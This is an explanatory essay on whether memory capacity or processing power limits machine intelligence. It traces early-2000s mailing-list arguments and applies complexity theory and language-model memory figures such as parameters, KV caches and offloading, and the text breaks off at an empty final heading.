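# Is memory or processing power the limit on machine intelligence, and can distributed memory replace local memory?

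## Memory, processing power and the claim that memory is the limit

Every computer has a processor, which calculates, and a memory, which holds the data it calculates with. An artificial intelligence needs enough of both, and people have argued for decades about which matters more. One argument, which developed on two Internet mailing lists around 2001, is that memory does. According to this argument, a machine with a slow processor can still think any thought if it has enough time, but a machine with too little memory can never think certain thoughts, and memory on distant machines cannot make up the shortfall. If that is right, faster processors alone will not produce a more intelligent machine, and a program spread over thousands of ordinary computers gains much less than their combined size suggests.

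### What processors and memory do

A processor performs simple operations, mostly additions and multiplications. Its *processing power* is how many of these it can do per second, which engineers measure in FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second). Memory holds programs and data as bytes. A gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes, and a terabyte (TB) is a thousand gigabytes. To add two numbers, the processor fetches both from memory, adds them and writes the result back. It may be idle while it waits for a fetch.

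No known kind of memory is large, fast and cheap at once, so designers combine several kinds. A small, fast store called the cache sits on the processor chip and keeps copies of data the processor used recently. Larger, slower stores sit behind it. The figures below are round numbers for ordinary machines of the mid-2020s.

| Kind of memory | Typical size | Typical delay for one access |
|---|---|---|
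| Cache on the processor chip | up to some hundreds of megabytes | 1 to 50 billionths of a second |
| Main memory | tens of gigabytes to a few terabytes | about 100 billionths of a second |
| Solid-state drive | one to tens of terabytes | about 100 millionths of a second |
| Hard disk | up to some tens of terabytes | about 10 thousandths of a second |

If these delays were scaled up so that the fastest cache took one second to return data, main memory would take a minute and a half, a solid-state drive more than a day, and a hard disk almost four months.

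The question "How much memory does it have?" is incomplete because it covers only capacity, and bandwidth and latency also affect how fast a machine can work. *Memory capacity* is the number of bytes a machine can hold ready for use. *Memory bandwidth* is the number of bytes per second that can move between memory and processor. *Latency* is the delay between requesting a piece of data and receiving it. On a hard disk, latency can slow a program far more than bandwidth does. Suppose a program needs a million pieces of data, four kilobytes each, and each piece determines which one it must request next. At 10 milliseconds per request, the job takes nearly three hours. If the same pieces lie end to end on the disk, and the disk delivers 200 megabytes per second, the job takes about twenty seconds. The disk's capacity and bandwidth are the same in both cases, but the first job takes longer because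 the program has to wait a million separate times.

*Local memory* is attached directly to the processor that uses it. *Distributed memory* is spread across several machines, so a processor reaches the parts on other machines through a network, which adds latency and usually reduces bandwidth.

### What a language model keeps in memory

Most of today's AI systems are neural networks. A neural network produces an output by combining its input with a very large set of stored numbers, called *parameters*, through multiplication and addition. In *training*, a computer sets the parameters by running the network over an enormous amount of text, comparing its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed, and the network only reads them when in use.

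Llama 3 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each, a common format, the parameters alone take up 140 GB. In *MLSYS·IM*, a framework for estimating what machine-learning hardware can do, Reddi (2026) compares this figure with the capacity of the H100, a processor that Nvidia sells for AI work. One H100 has 80 GB of local memory and reads it at 3.35 TB per second. The model does not fit, so Reddi's example splits it between two H100s, which must spend some of their time synchronizing. Newer processors have two to three times as much memory, and the largest can hold the whole model. An operator without such a processor can also use *offloading*, which means keeping part of the model in slower storage, such as main memory or a solid-state drive, and reading it in when the processor needs it.

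The number of parameters also determines the amount of calculation. By the formulas Reddi collects, a network in use does about two operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) it processes, and a network in training does about six. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is about 140 billion operations per token in use and 420 billion in training. Training also needs more memory, because the computer must store the pending correction for each parameter and a running record of past corrections. A common training setup takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.1 TB for this model, eight times what the finished model needs.

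A model that writes one token at a time for one user must read all 140 GB of parameters for each token and does 140 billion operations with them, or about one operation per byte. Engineers call this ratio *arithmetic intensity*. Some newer networks, called *mixtures of experts*, store many parameters but use only some of them for each token. This reduces the calculation and reading, but the machine must still hold all the parameters.

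A second store grows while the model works. To choose its next token, a language model refers back to the text that it has already processed. Each of its layers computes two lists of numbers for every token, a "key", against which later tokens can check whether this one is relevant to them, and a "value", which they take in if it is. The model could compute these afresh at every step. Instead it keeps them, and the stored collection is the *KV cache*. Its size in bytes is

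2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number,

for one conversation, where the heads are parallel units within a layer and the 2 stands for key and value. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 heads that store keys and values, and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number each token adds about a third of a megabyte, and a text of 100,000 tokens adds 33 GB. The KV cache is already a small exception to any sharp division between the two resources, since a machine without room for it can recompute what it would have held and pay in processing power.

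The parameters hold what the network learned in training, and the KV cache holds its current context. When a conversation ends, the system normally discards the cache and the parameters remain unchanged. This is why many people had come to complain by 2026, including on the AI discussion forum LessWrong, that memory is the bottleneck of AI because a model starts every conversation from nothing. Their complaint is about what a system records and retrieves and has little to do with how many bytes the hardware can hold, whereas the 2001 argument is about the hardware. A few megabytes of well-kept notes would solve much of the problem they describe, but a machine with unlimited memory would still forget if its designers gave it no way to save what it had learned.

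### The argument in four premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs:

1. What a mind can grasp depends on the size of the model of the world that it can hold.
2. A mind with too little memory for a given thought can never have that thought, however long it runs.
3. A mind with too slow a processor can have the thought all the same, only later.
4. Memory on distant machines cannot do the work of local memory.

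Therefore the limit on a machine's intelligence is its local memory.

All four premises have to hold. If the second fails, a machine can trade time for memory, and a shortage of memory only makes it slower. If the third fails, processing power is also a limit. If the fourth fails, a machine short of memory can use other machines' memory over the network. The first two premises concern capacity, the third concerns processing power, and the fourth concerns latency and bandwidth.

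The numbered list is a reconstruction. No known message in the archives of the two mailing lists states all four premises together, or says concisely that memory limits how intelligent a mind can be while the processor limits only how fast it thinks. The parts of the argument appear there separately, most of them in messages by James Rogers, a programmer with experience of distributed systems. One of the lists, Extropians, was a forum for people who hoped that technology would help humanity overcome its biological limits. The other, SL4, dealt with the prospect of machines more intelligent than people.

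### Capacity and the size of a thought

The first premise comes closest to being stated outright in a November 2001 thread on the Extropians list. The writer Damien Broderick had suggested that people might be unable to follow an utterance by a much greater mind, even if the speaker translated it into English piece by piece, because they could not hold all its parts in mind at once for long enough. Bradbury (2001), in *Intelligence scaling*, called this a key point. He added that two British mathematicians seemed to have shown that a small gain in "capacity" produces a great deal of effective intelligence, and hoped that someone better qualified would explain their methods.

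Rogers (2001) replied the next day, in *Re: Intelligence scaling*, that he had reached a similar mathematical result in 2000 and had discussed it in private forums. In his version, a linear increase in capacity ("RAM, neurons, etc") brings an exponential increase in the size of the model that an intelligence can handle with the same predictive accuracy. He warned that if modest additions of hardware produce vast gains, then little separates a useful but dull AI from a superintelligent one, and builders of the first could create the second by accident.

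Rogers gave no derivation for the exponential claim, though it may hold for some kinds of model. Each added bit of memory does double the number of states a machine can be in, so ten bits distinguish 1,024 states and twenty bits more than a million. But distinguishing that many states doesn't mean a machine can predict a world of that size. To predict a process with a million states and no regularity, it needs something like a table with a million entries. A shorter description is enough only if the process has patterns, and how short it can be depends on those patterns.

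Some of the missing reasoning may lie in a December 2000 exchange about finite state machines, devices that can be in only a fixed number of states. Every real computer is one. Rogers (2000), in *Re: Immortality*, argued that an observer's memory limits what the observer can predict about such a machine, and that fairly reliable prediction takes only a tiny fraction of the memory needed to map all its states. In a passage that Rogers (2000) answered in *Finite state machinery*, John Clark objected that for some programs nobody knows a shortcut for telling whether they will stop before they run out of memory, and that one cannot even assign odds. Clark's example is evidence against any general law. Memory capacity alone does not determine how much of the world a mind can predict, because a small model can predict some processes while no model yet found can predict others.

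In the second half of his November 2001 message, which bears on premise 2, Rogers wrote that a model too small for its subject predicts worse than chance because of aliasing. In signal processing, aliasing occurs when samples taken too far apart produce a pattern that is not there, as when the wheels of a coach in an old film seem to turn backwards. His only illustration was a guess that human brains have barely enough capacity to model a complex universe, and that large-scale religious belief might be a result. The claim is not true in general, because even a very small program can guess at random and do no worse than chance. A particular small model can still mislead someone who trusts it too far. This defect also differs from the one in premise 2, because a mind with an aliased model does have a thought about the matter, though a wrong one.

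Rogers did not mention processors in that message. The contrast between memory and speed comes from elsewhere.

### A mind that is only slow

The idea that too little processing speed only makes a machine take longer is older than the lists. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, raised it in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought it possible, though farfetched, that someone might build the equal of a human on weaker hardware if they accepted a being that was "literally slow".

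The contrast appeared on the Extropians list in April 2000, after a Stanford symposium on whether robots would replace humanity. Someone had asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had his own rule for matching memory to speed, whether computers of the day could run a machine intelligence if people knew how to write one. Both seemed to answer that the storage and processing power were lacking. In *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, Linksvayer (2000) wrote that he could understand storage as an obstacle, but asked of an intelligent program on very slow hardware, "why can't it just be really slow?" His question is the earliest known statement on the list of the asymmetry between premises 2 and 3.

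Brown (2000), in *RE: Hofstadter Symposium*, conceded that a slow machine with enough storage could in principle run a human-level AI, but argued that this didn't matter because an AI running a million times slower than a person would be useless. At that rate, one second of human thought would take eleven and a half days, and an hour's conversation more than a century. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, disagreed, arguing that such a program could rewrite its own code, however slowly, would run faster on the next year's machines, and would prove to a sponsor that the problem of intelligence was solved.

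Rogers took the same side a year later. Rogers (2001), in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, argued that what counts in an AI is the interaction and complexity of its data, so almost any reasonable piece of silicon should do. When pressed on what "reasonable" meant, Rogers (2001), in a second message that day, dismissed the question, saying that an AI is an AI even if no hardware runs it fast enough to be of use. Fehlinger (2001), in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, replied with the old joke that in theory theory and practice are the same, and in practice they are not. He also argued that if intelligence depends on competition among huge, varying populations of active elements, as some neuroscientists held, then a conventional computer has to simulate all of it and would need more than ten times as many components as the brain. On that view, a machine too small for the simulation could not make up for it by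 running longer, so Fehlinger's objection to premise 3 leads back to premise 2.

None of them disputed that, in principle, a slower machine can do the same work by running longer. They disagreed about whether this is useful in practice, which depends on how slow a machine can be before its results take too long.

### Distant memory

The clearest source for the fourth premise is a message of 27 May 2001. Yudkowsky had claimed that the Internet already held enough poorly defended computing power for a greater-than-human intelligence. Rogers (2001), in *AI over the Internet*, replied that computing spread over slow, high-latency links does not suit "essentially *every* plausible AI architecture". *Re: AI over the Internet* (Rogers, 2001) explains that the data in any AI must be strongly interdependent. The message of 27 May allows that an AI could grow by adding networked machines "on an extremely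 local basis", for example in a basement, so Rogers did not object to all distribution. His premise is therefore narrower than the fourth premise, and "local" in the conclusion must include a room full of machines to match what he wrote.

Rogers was concerned with memory's speed as well as its capacity. In April 2001, answering a question about how fast memory bandwidth was growing, Rogers (2001) argued in *Re: Human-level CPU power crossover date* that processors were already waiting on their memory and that a faster processor could not make up for slow delivery of data. He turned to how much data a mind could hold only that autumn. Combining the messages into a single doctrine that "memory is the limit" easily obscures this change of subject.

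Prices from 2000 show why storage capacity should be considered separately from the speed at which a processor can read it. In a talk that October, published as *Infinite Memory and Bandwidth* (2001), the computer scientist Raj Reddy put the price of a 30 GB disk at about $100. Five such disks, costing about $500, could have stored the 140 GB of the 70-billion-parameter model. Storage was cheap, but an ordinary computer of that year had only a few hundred megabytes of main memory, far too little to hold the model where a processor could read it quickly.

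### Hard limits and binding constraints

"Memory is the limit" can mean two things. A *hard limit* is a shortage that makes a task impossible however long the machine runs. A *binding constraint* is the resource for which a small increase would raise ability more than an equally costly increase in any other. The second term comes from optimisation, and Reddi uses it similarly for the bottleneck whose removal would speed a system up most. Every computer needs memory, but a company whose processors are fully used while half its memory is empty would gain nothing by buying more memory. Memory can also be the best thing to buy next even if every task could be done without the extra memory.

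Premises 2 and 3 are about hard limits, but much of what people say in favour of memory supports only the weaker claim. A recent example is *Why AI changes the economics of computer memory* (2025), which is in one respect the closest modern counterpart to premise 1. It holds that the size of the active workspace "tends to set the size of the thought". It argues that an ordinary program needs room for its working set, the data in current use, and gains little from more memory, while a system that reasons can always use more to keep additional evidence and hypotheses in view. Its main illustration is an AI scientist that has an entire research field in active memory, and so notices that a forgotten 2007 experiment contradicts a result published yesterday. With modest memory, the same system works through one paper at a time.

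This is a case for memory as a binding constraint. Each additional gigabyte helps, though slightly less than the one before, and even by the essay's account present systems do not yet show the full pattern. The argument does not show that the scientist with modest memory could never find the contradiction. That system might compare the papers in pairs, record what it found and reach the contradiction years later. Premise 2 depends on whether some connections cannot be found this way because they appear only when all the material is considered at once.

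The 2025 essay also interprets premise 1 differently from Rogers. Rogers wrote about the size of the model a mind uses to predict the world, which in a language model corresponds most closely to the parameters. Broderick's remark and the essay concern how much a mind can attend to at one time, which is closer to the KV cache. A network can have many parameters and a small KV cache, or the reverse, so evidence about parameters does not automatically apply to the KV cache.

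Anyone who claims a hard limit should be able to say roughly where it is. A later comment on LessWrong guessed that an AI able to do much of anything would need at least tens of terabytes. The commenter reasoned that an accurate model of a few dozen water molecules already takes gigabytes, and that conversing with half the world at once requires memory to keep track of the conversations. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* estimates about 100 TB for the human brain by counting synapses. The water example proves little, since a chemist can reason about water without mentally simulating its molecules, and the number of conversations a system can hold at once is a separate matter from how difficult a thought it can have. Llama 3 70B takes up 140 GB, less than a fiftieth of even ten terabytes, and it writes essays and working programs. The guess was therefore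 far too high as a threshold for doing anything useful, though it could still be right for abilities that such a model lacks.

Rogers (2001), replying to Yudkowsky on 28 May, wrote that the inefficiency of the Internet might keep a growing AI from ever reaching the point of takeoff, and called this "a real hard limit, for now at least". In the same message he estimated that work which takes a basement cluster a day might take years over the Internet. That work would still get done, so by the definition above he was describing a severe delay and using "hard limit" loosely.

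## Does too little memory set a hard limit?

A memory of S bits can be in at most 2^S different states, and a machine can use what it has learned only if its current state reflects it. For some tasks, premise 2 follows directly from this. Suppose a machine receives a 1,000-bit message once and must later tell whether a second message is the same. There are 2^1000 possible first messages, but a machine with 999 bits of memory has at most 2^999 states, so at least two different messages leave it in the same state. If the second message is one of those two, the machine will give the same answer whichever of them came first, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases, however long it runs.

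The difficulty disappears if the machine can reread both messages. It can then compare them one bit at a time, storing only its place in the messages, which takes ten bits, and the bit it is comparing. So counting states proves a hard limit only for information that the machine cannot reread or calculate.

A directory of a million random ten-digit telephone numbers takes about 4.2 MB to store, because each number carries about 33 bits and can't be worked out from the others. A machine with 3 MB of memory and no access to the directory cannot reproduce them all. A million digits of π in base 16 take half a megabyte to store, but a short program can compute any one of them using very little memory. Names, dates and the meanings of words are more like the telephone numbers, and a neural network has to store them in its parameters, each of which can hold a limited amount of information.

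The number of possible states also limits how long a machine can keep doing anything new. Without new input, it must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. In practice, this limit is so high that even a small computer will never run out of states. The Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, had 64 kilobytes of memory, or 524,288 bits, so the number of its possible states has more than 157,000 digits.

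### More memory solves more problems

Richard Stearns, Juris Hartmanis and Philip Lewis proved a more general result in 1965, the *space hierarchy theorem* ("space" means memory). If the ratio of one memory allowance to another grows without limit as the input length n increases, then some problem can be solved within the larger allowance but not within the smaller one, however long the machine runs.

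The proof constructs such a problem. The input is a program's description, and the correct answer is the opposite of what that program outputs when run on its own description within the larger allowance. If some program solved this problem within the smaller allowance, then on long enough inputs it would also run within the larger one, and the correct answer for its own description would be the opposite of the answer it gives. Its answer would therefore be wrong, so no such program can exist.

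A less contrived example is deciding whether a given program will halt without using more than k bits of memory. John Clark raised almost exactly this puzzle on the Extropians list in 2000, when he objected that nobody knew a shortcut for some programs. The hierarchy theorem implies that no method can answer every such question with much less than k bits. Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) that the problem also takes nearly n² steps on a standard theoretical machine, though n cells of memory are enough.

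Premise 2 is therefore true in the sense that some thoughts lie beyond any given amount of memory. But the theorem does not help locate the limit for a particular task. It concerns the hardest cases of a problem as the inputs grow without end, and it gives no figure for how many gigabytes a machine needs to understand chemistry or hold a conversation.

### What time can buy

Unlike time, memory can be reused, because a processor can overwrite a memory cell. *You Need Much Less Memory than Time* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a 2025 result by Williams as the first to show a stark difference between the two resources. A program that runs for t steps can use at most about t memory cells. How much less memory would be enough if there were no limit on running time?

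John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant gave the first general answer in 1977. They studied the *multitape Turing machine*, an idealised computer with a few long tapes divided into cells. Each tape has a head that reads or writes one cell at a time and moves at most one cell per step. They showed that such a machine can do any t-step computation with about t/log t cells.

In the slides of an October 2025 talk, Williams explains their method as a game with pebbles. Each dot in a drawing stands for a block of consecutive steps in the computation, and arrows lead to it from the earlier blocks whose results it needs. A pebble on a dot means that the block's result is in memory. The player may place a pebble on a dot when all the dots with arrows into it have pebbles, and may remove a pebble at any time. Removing one frees memory, but the player may have to compute that block again later.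 With v dots and only a few arrows into each, about v/log v pebbles are always enough. Some drawings need that many, so no strategy can guarantee using far fewer.

The saving is small and very slow to obtain. Ignoring constant factors, it reduces a million cells to about 50,000 for a computation of a million steps. *Simulating time with square-root space* (2025), notes on a talk Williams gave that April, says that a related method for evaluating circuits takes time exponential in the circuit's size.

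Williams reduced the memory to about the square root of t log t, or roughly 4,500 cells for a million steps. He built on a 2024 algorithm by James Cook and Ian Mertz, which does its work in memory that is already full. Suppose two cells hold the numbers 5 and 3, which another part of the program still needs. The machine wants to multiply two further values, x = 2 and y = 4, without giving them cells of their own. It adds x to the first cell and y to the second, then subtracts each again, and along the way it collects four products:

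(5 + 2)(3 + 4) − (5 + 2) × 3 − 5 × (3 + 4) + 5 × 3 = 49 − 21 − 35 + 15 = 8.

At the end, the two cells hold 5 and 3 as before, and the machine has computed 2 × 4. It had to work out x twice, once to add it and once to subtract it, and it had to do the same for y. If x and y are results of such calculations, the number of repetitions doubles with each level. Cook and Mertz extended this idea from products to arbitrary functions.

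Williams applies the method of Cook and Mertz to a computation of t steps, split into blocks of b steps. A head can move only b cells in b steps, so about b cells can hold everything that a block reads and writes. He arranges the t/b blocks as a tree, in which each result depends on the results below it. An ordinary program would keep one result for each level of the tree, which takes b × t/b = t cells and so saves no memory. With the Cook and Mertz method, all levels share the same b cells, and each level adds only about log b bits to record the machine's place. The total is about b + (t/b) log b. Increasing b raises the first term and lowers the second, and the total is smallest when b is about the square root of t log t.

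Saving memory this way makes the computation much slower. The method takes time on the order of 2^b for each block of b steps. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors* (Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan, 2026) gives a total running time of 2^O(√(T log T)) for simulating T steps. Even if the constant in the exponent were one, simulating a million steps would take a number of steps with more than 1,300 digits. A computer running a billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed a number of steps with 27 digits.

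The proof also relies on a tape head being able to reach only nearby cells, while an ordinary computer can jump anywhere in its memory. In b steps, an ordinary computer may need results from so many earlier blocks that even the list of which block depends on which becomes too long to store. Williams makes an exception for programs whose order of memory access is fixed in advance. A plain neural network of a given size is such a program, since it uses its parameters in the same order whatever the text. In 2025 he listed the question as open for all other programs.

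Henzinger and colleagues report that a 2026 manuscript from OpenAI has since answered this question. According to the manuscript, a machine with one tape can do T steps in about T^(2/5) memory. A one-tape machine needs about T² steps to simulate T steps of an ordinary computer, so those T steps can be done in about (T²)^(2/5) = T^(4/5) memory. For a million steps, that is about 63,000 cells, but this figure leaves out a logarithmic factor that could cancel the saving.

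Henzinger and colleagues study *catalytic* memory, which is full of other data but which a program may borrow if it restores that data afterward. Cook and Mertz's 2024 algorithm needs more than polynomial time to evaluate a tree. With enough borrowed memory, Henzinger and colleagues do it in polynomial time and with less free memory. A program can therefore use extra time to make up for limited memory, or use extra memory to save time, even if that memory is already full.

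These results count only a program's working memory. They leave out the memory that holds its input, which they assume the program can reread any number of times. A language model's parameters are part of that input. The theorems therefore weaken premise 2 for working memory, but not for stored knowledge such as the telephone numbers.

### A model too large for fast memory

The trade becomes practical when the data are already stored somewhere and are only slow to reach. The 140 GB of parameters in Llama 3 70B do not fit into the 80 GB of local memory on an H100. But the network uses its 80 layers one after another, so the processor never needs the whole model at once. It can read the first layer (about 1.75 GB) from a solid-state drive, do that layer's calculations, overwrite it with the second layer, and continue through the last. A layer can also be divided into smaller pieces. The output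 is the same as if all the parameters had been in local memory.

Reddi estimates the speed of such a system by taking, for each layer, the longer of the time to read it and the time to calculate with it. A good solid-state drive delivers about 7 GB per second, so reading one layer takes a quarter of a second, while an H100 does the arithmetic in a few millionths of a second. The speed therefore depends on reading. The machine needs 20 seconds to read the whole model and must read it again for every token, though it can produce a token for each of many users in the same pass. A processor with room for the whole model could read it in about 42 milliseconds at the H100's 3.35 TB per second.

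| Where the parameters are | Time per token | An answer of 500 tokens | A million tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local memory, 3.35 TB per second | 42 milliseconds | 21 seconds | 12 hours |
| Solid-state drive, 7 GB per second | 20 seconds | 2 hours 47 minutes | 231 days |

The shortage of fast memory makes the machine nearly 500 times slower. That is too slow for a usable chatbot, but the machine can still perform every computation that the larger one can.

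The same was true in 2001. The five disks that would have held this model for about $500 could each read perhaps 30 MB per second. Reading all the parameters, one disk after another, would have taken about an hour and a quarter, so an ordinary computer of that year could have run the model at under twenty tokens a day, ignoring the time for arithmetic. People lacked the parameters and had no way to train them. Even if the LessWrong comment is right that a capable AI needs at least tens of terabytes, that would not set a hard limit today. Ten terabytes fit on one or a few drives, and a machine reading 7 GB per second could get through them in 24 minutes.

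Total storage is the only remaining hard limit. If the machine's drives hold 100 GB and the model takes 140 GB, 40 GB of the model won't fit, and changing the order in which data is read can't fix that. An engineer can store each parameter in fewer bits or train a smaller network, but the result is a different model, which may store less knowledge.

### When the context does not fit

The parameters take up a fixed amount of memory while a model runs, but the KV cache grows with every token, by about 0.33 MB in Llama 3 70B. Llama 3.1 70B, a later version with the same dimensions, accepts texts of up to 131,072 tokens, about the length of a long novel. At that length the cache takes 43 GB. Two H100s have 160 GB in total, and the parameters leave at most 20 GB of that for the cache, enough for about 61,000 tokens, or less than half of the novel.

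But the machine could recompute the whole cache from the text and the parameters, and the text takes only about half a megabyte, or one eighty-thousandth of the size of the cache. A machine could keep the text, discard the cache and process the whole novel again for each new token. If it worked layer by layer and discarded each layer's keys and values before starting the next, a few gigabytes would be enough. At 140 billion operations per token, a full pass over 131,072 tokens takes about 18 million billion operations, or 18 seconds at roughly the H100's peak speed. Comparing each token with all the earlier ones more than doubles that, to some forty seconds for each new token. Doing without the cache would therefore make the machine much slower, but it could still do the task.

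Partial recomputation takes much less computation. In each layer, the network computes a token's key and value from the same list of numbers, the layer's input. *XQUANT* (Tomar, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) stores this input and recomputes the key and value whenever the model needs them. This halves the memory in older models, where the input, key and value are equally long. *XQUANT* also rounds each stored number from sixteen bits to between two and four. A second version stores only the differences between the inputs of successive layers, which are small and lose less accuracy when rounded.

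Rounding makes the model slightly less accurate, and Tomar and colleagues measure the loss in *perplexity*. A perplexity of 6 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among six equally likely ones. The basic method reduced memory by a factor of about 7.7 and raised perplexity by less than 0.1. With Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia text, the version that stores differences raised perplexity by 0.01 when it reduced memory by a factor of 10, and by 0.1 when it reduced memory by a factor of 12.5. These increases are small, since the model's perplexity on such text is a little over 5. But perplexity is an average over many tokens, so it can hide an occasional serious mistake, such as a wrong digit in a long number.

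Newer models gain less because their designers have already shrunk the cache. In Llama 3 70B, each token's keys and values take up 2,048 numbers per layer and the layer's input takes up 8,192, so storing the input unchanged would require four times as much memory. For models of this design, Tomar and colleagues first compress the input into a shorter list. They report that their method shrinks the cache by a factor of about 6.7 and raises perplexity by about 0.1. If the same ratio held for Llama 3 70B, its 43 GB cache would shrink to about 6.4 GB. Most of the saving in all these figures comes from rounding, and recomputation contributes at most a factor of two. Tomar and colleagues concede that the extra arithmetic may slow a model down on today's hardware.

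A system can instead discard part of the cache, for example by keeping only the last few thousand tokens or the ones the model has referred to most. It has to choose carefully what to keep, because earlier work that Tomar and colleagues cite found that the first few tokens of a text matter far more than their content suggests. A model that has discarded a passage is in the same position as the machine with 999 bits. If the passage contained a telephone number, the model no longer has it. The system can reread the original text if it is still on a drive, but something has to prompt it to look first.

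Finished reasoning is safer to erase than source material. Suppose a problem splits into ten parts, each of which takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and ends in a 200-token result. A model that keeps everything needs a cache for 100,000 tokens, or 33 GB. If it erases the reasoning after each part and keeps only the result, it never needs more than about 12,000 tokens, or 4 GB. With this kind of erasure, a language model of fixed size can in principle carry out any Turing machine computation in a context whose length is at most a constant multiple of the memory the machine uses, though it needs some extra tokens for each step. In practice, the model must identify which results it will need later, and its summary may leave out a detail that turns out to be important.

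### Whether some thoughts need everything at once

The AI scientist in the previous section couldn't fit an entire research field in its memory, so it compared papers two at a time. Could there be connections it would never find because they appear only when all the papers are in memory together?

Even with unlimited memory, a processor combines only a few numbers at a time and keeps the intermediate results. When a language model refers back to a long text, it compares the current token with each earlier one and forms a weighted average of their values. It can read the cache from a drive one part at a time, adding each part's contribution to a running total. The result is the same as with the whole cache in fast memory, apart from tiny rounding differences. Reading the 43 GB cache at 7 GB per second adds about six seconds per token. So if the machine can store all the papers and its own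 notes, limited fast memory does not by itself stop it from making a connection.

The delay can still be enormous if the system works badly. Among 10,000 papers there are about 50 million pairs, and at one minute per pair, the scientist with modest memory would need 95 years to compare them all. Some contradictions appear only when three particular papers are read together. There are 167 billion sets of three, which would take more than 300,000 years to check at the same pace. A system that indexes the papers' claims by subject can ignore almost all of these combinations. But the index works only if someone anticipated which claims belong together, so it can miss unexpected connections. The best practical case for premise 2 is that a machine with too little fast memory might never reach such a thought in any useful time, even though it could in principle.

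### The home computer and its cassettes

If total storage sets the hard limit, it matters what counts as part of the machine. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, an essay on LessWrong, looks for a computer too small to run a dangerous artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and suggests the Commodore 64. The essay argues that a person's vocabulary of about 20,000 words would not fit into 64 kilobytes without compression, since a plain list of 10,000 common words already takes 75,880 bytes. Definitions would need even more room, so the machine could not use language fluently.

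This is the state-counting argument applied to language, and it is stronger than it looks. Compression might make the list of words fit, but a speaker also has to know what the words mean, and a program could not regenerate most of that knowledge from rules. The essay suggests that 64 kilobytes would probably be ample for the code of a program that trains and runs a language model, but the data will not fit.

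The Commodore 64 could also load programs and data from cassettes. The essay counts a disk drive under the computer's control as additional, somewhat slow memory, but treats a cassette recorder as making little difference if a person has to press "play" or "record". This distinction is sensible if the owner decides which cassette to play, because the machine then can't go back to a fact when it needs one. But suppose the owner follows instructions on the screen, fetches whichever numbered cassette the program specifies, and records whatever data it needs to save. The program can then reach the data on every cassette the owner has, as it could with a slow disk drive. The cassettes add to the machine's storage, so the 64 kilobytes no longer set a hard limit.

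The machine's ability to record data also matters. The essay rates write-once media as safer than rewritable media of the same capacity. Read-only cassettes could still hold all of a model's parameters, since these do not change in use. But the machine would have to keep its growing KV cache in its own 64 kilobytes, and for a long text it would have to recompute nearly everything.

Llama 3 70B could in principle run on such a system. The 8,192 numbers that pass from one layer to the next take up 16 kilobytes at two bytes each, which leaves room for a small program and a few parameters at a time. One side of a cassette held about 100 kilobytes and took half an hour to play, so the parameters would fill 1.4 million sides. Generating each token would require playing every side once, which would take 80 years, excluding the time to change cassettes. At the essay's figure of 25,000 operations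 per second for the Commodore 64, the arithmetic would add another 65 days per token.

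## Does too little processing power only cost time?

A slow processor only delays the answer if the program and its input stay the same and nobody needs the answer by a certain date. Each step depends only on the program, the input and the results of earlier steps, so a processor a thousand times slower goes through the same steps and reaches the same answer after a thousand times as long. The machine still needs room for its intermediate results, and on a very long job someone has to replace worn-out parts and copy the data before it decays. Under these conditions, premise 3 is true.

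The processor can even be a person. In 1948 Alan Turing described a chess program he had written for a "paper machine", meaning a person who follows written instructions and need not know how to play chess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, this was a forerunner of the Chinese room thought experiment.

### A clerk with unlimited files

The American philosopher John Searle published the Chinese Room argument in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the book to produce answers that convince them the room contains a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that running a program does not amount to understanding. Premise 3 doesn't depend on whether he was right, but his room is a useful test of it because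 the room can have any amount of memory and has almost no processing power.

Suppose the book describes Llama 3 70B. At 500 numbers to a page and 500 pages to a volume, the parameters fill 280,000 volumes. Each token takes about 140 billion operations. If the man does one operation every ten seconds without a break, he needs 44,000 years per token, and a reply of 50 tokens takes more than two million years. As long as successors take over from him and his notes survive, the reply will be the same as the one a pair of H100s would produce in seconds.

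In an undated essay for the Foresight Institute, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall estimates that the room is probably a quadrillion times slower than a person, so one second of ordinary thought would take it 32 million years. He then asks whether a better program could make up for this. He imagines the room running an AI that keeps improving its own program and can add unlimited cards and files, though the man gets no extra time to look at them. Hall counts speed as part of intelligence, and he measures a program's efficiency as its intelligence divided by its operations per second. If efficiency could rise without limit, the room could eventually think as fast as a person while the man still turned over cards at the same pace. Hall considers that clearly impossible, so he concludes that efficiency has an upper bound. A program that has reached the bound can only get faster on a faster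 processor.

His conclusion is sound, but his reason for it assumes files of a realistic size. Unlimited files could contain an answer to every possible question, arranged so that the first character leads to a building, the second to a room in it, and so on. If walking took no time, the man could answer a twenty-character question in twenty steps, but he would still need one step per character, so a bound remains. With 3,000 common characters, however, there are about 10^69 possible questions of that length, far more than the roughly 10^50 atoms in the Earth. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) makes the related objection to Searle that such a table grows exponentially with the length of the question and that no human clerk could use it quickly enough to fool anyone outside.

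Hall's argument also gives no figure for the bound. A program of realistic size probably needs far more than one operation per character, but nobody knows how many fewer than Llama's 140 billion per token would be enough. Efficiency matters outside engineering too. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that philosophical questions about minds depend partly on how efficiently a machine can compute something, not only on whether it can compute it at all.

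### Answers that come too late

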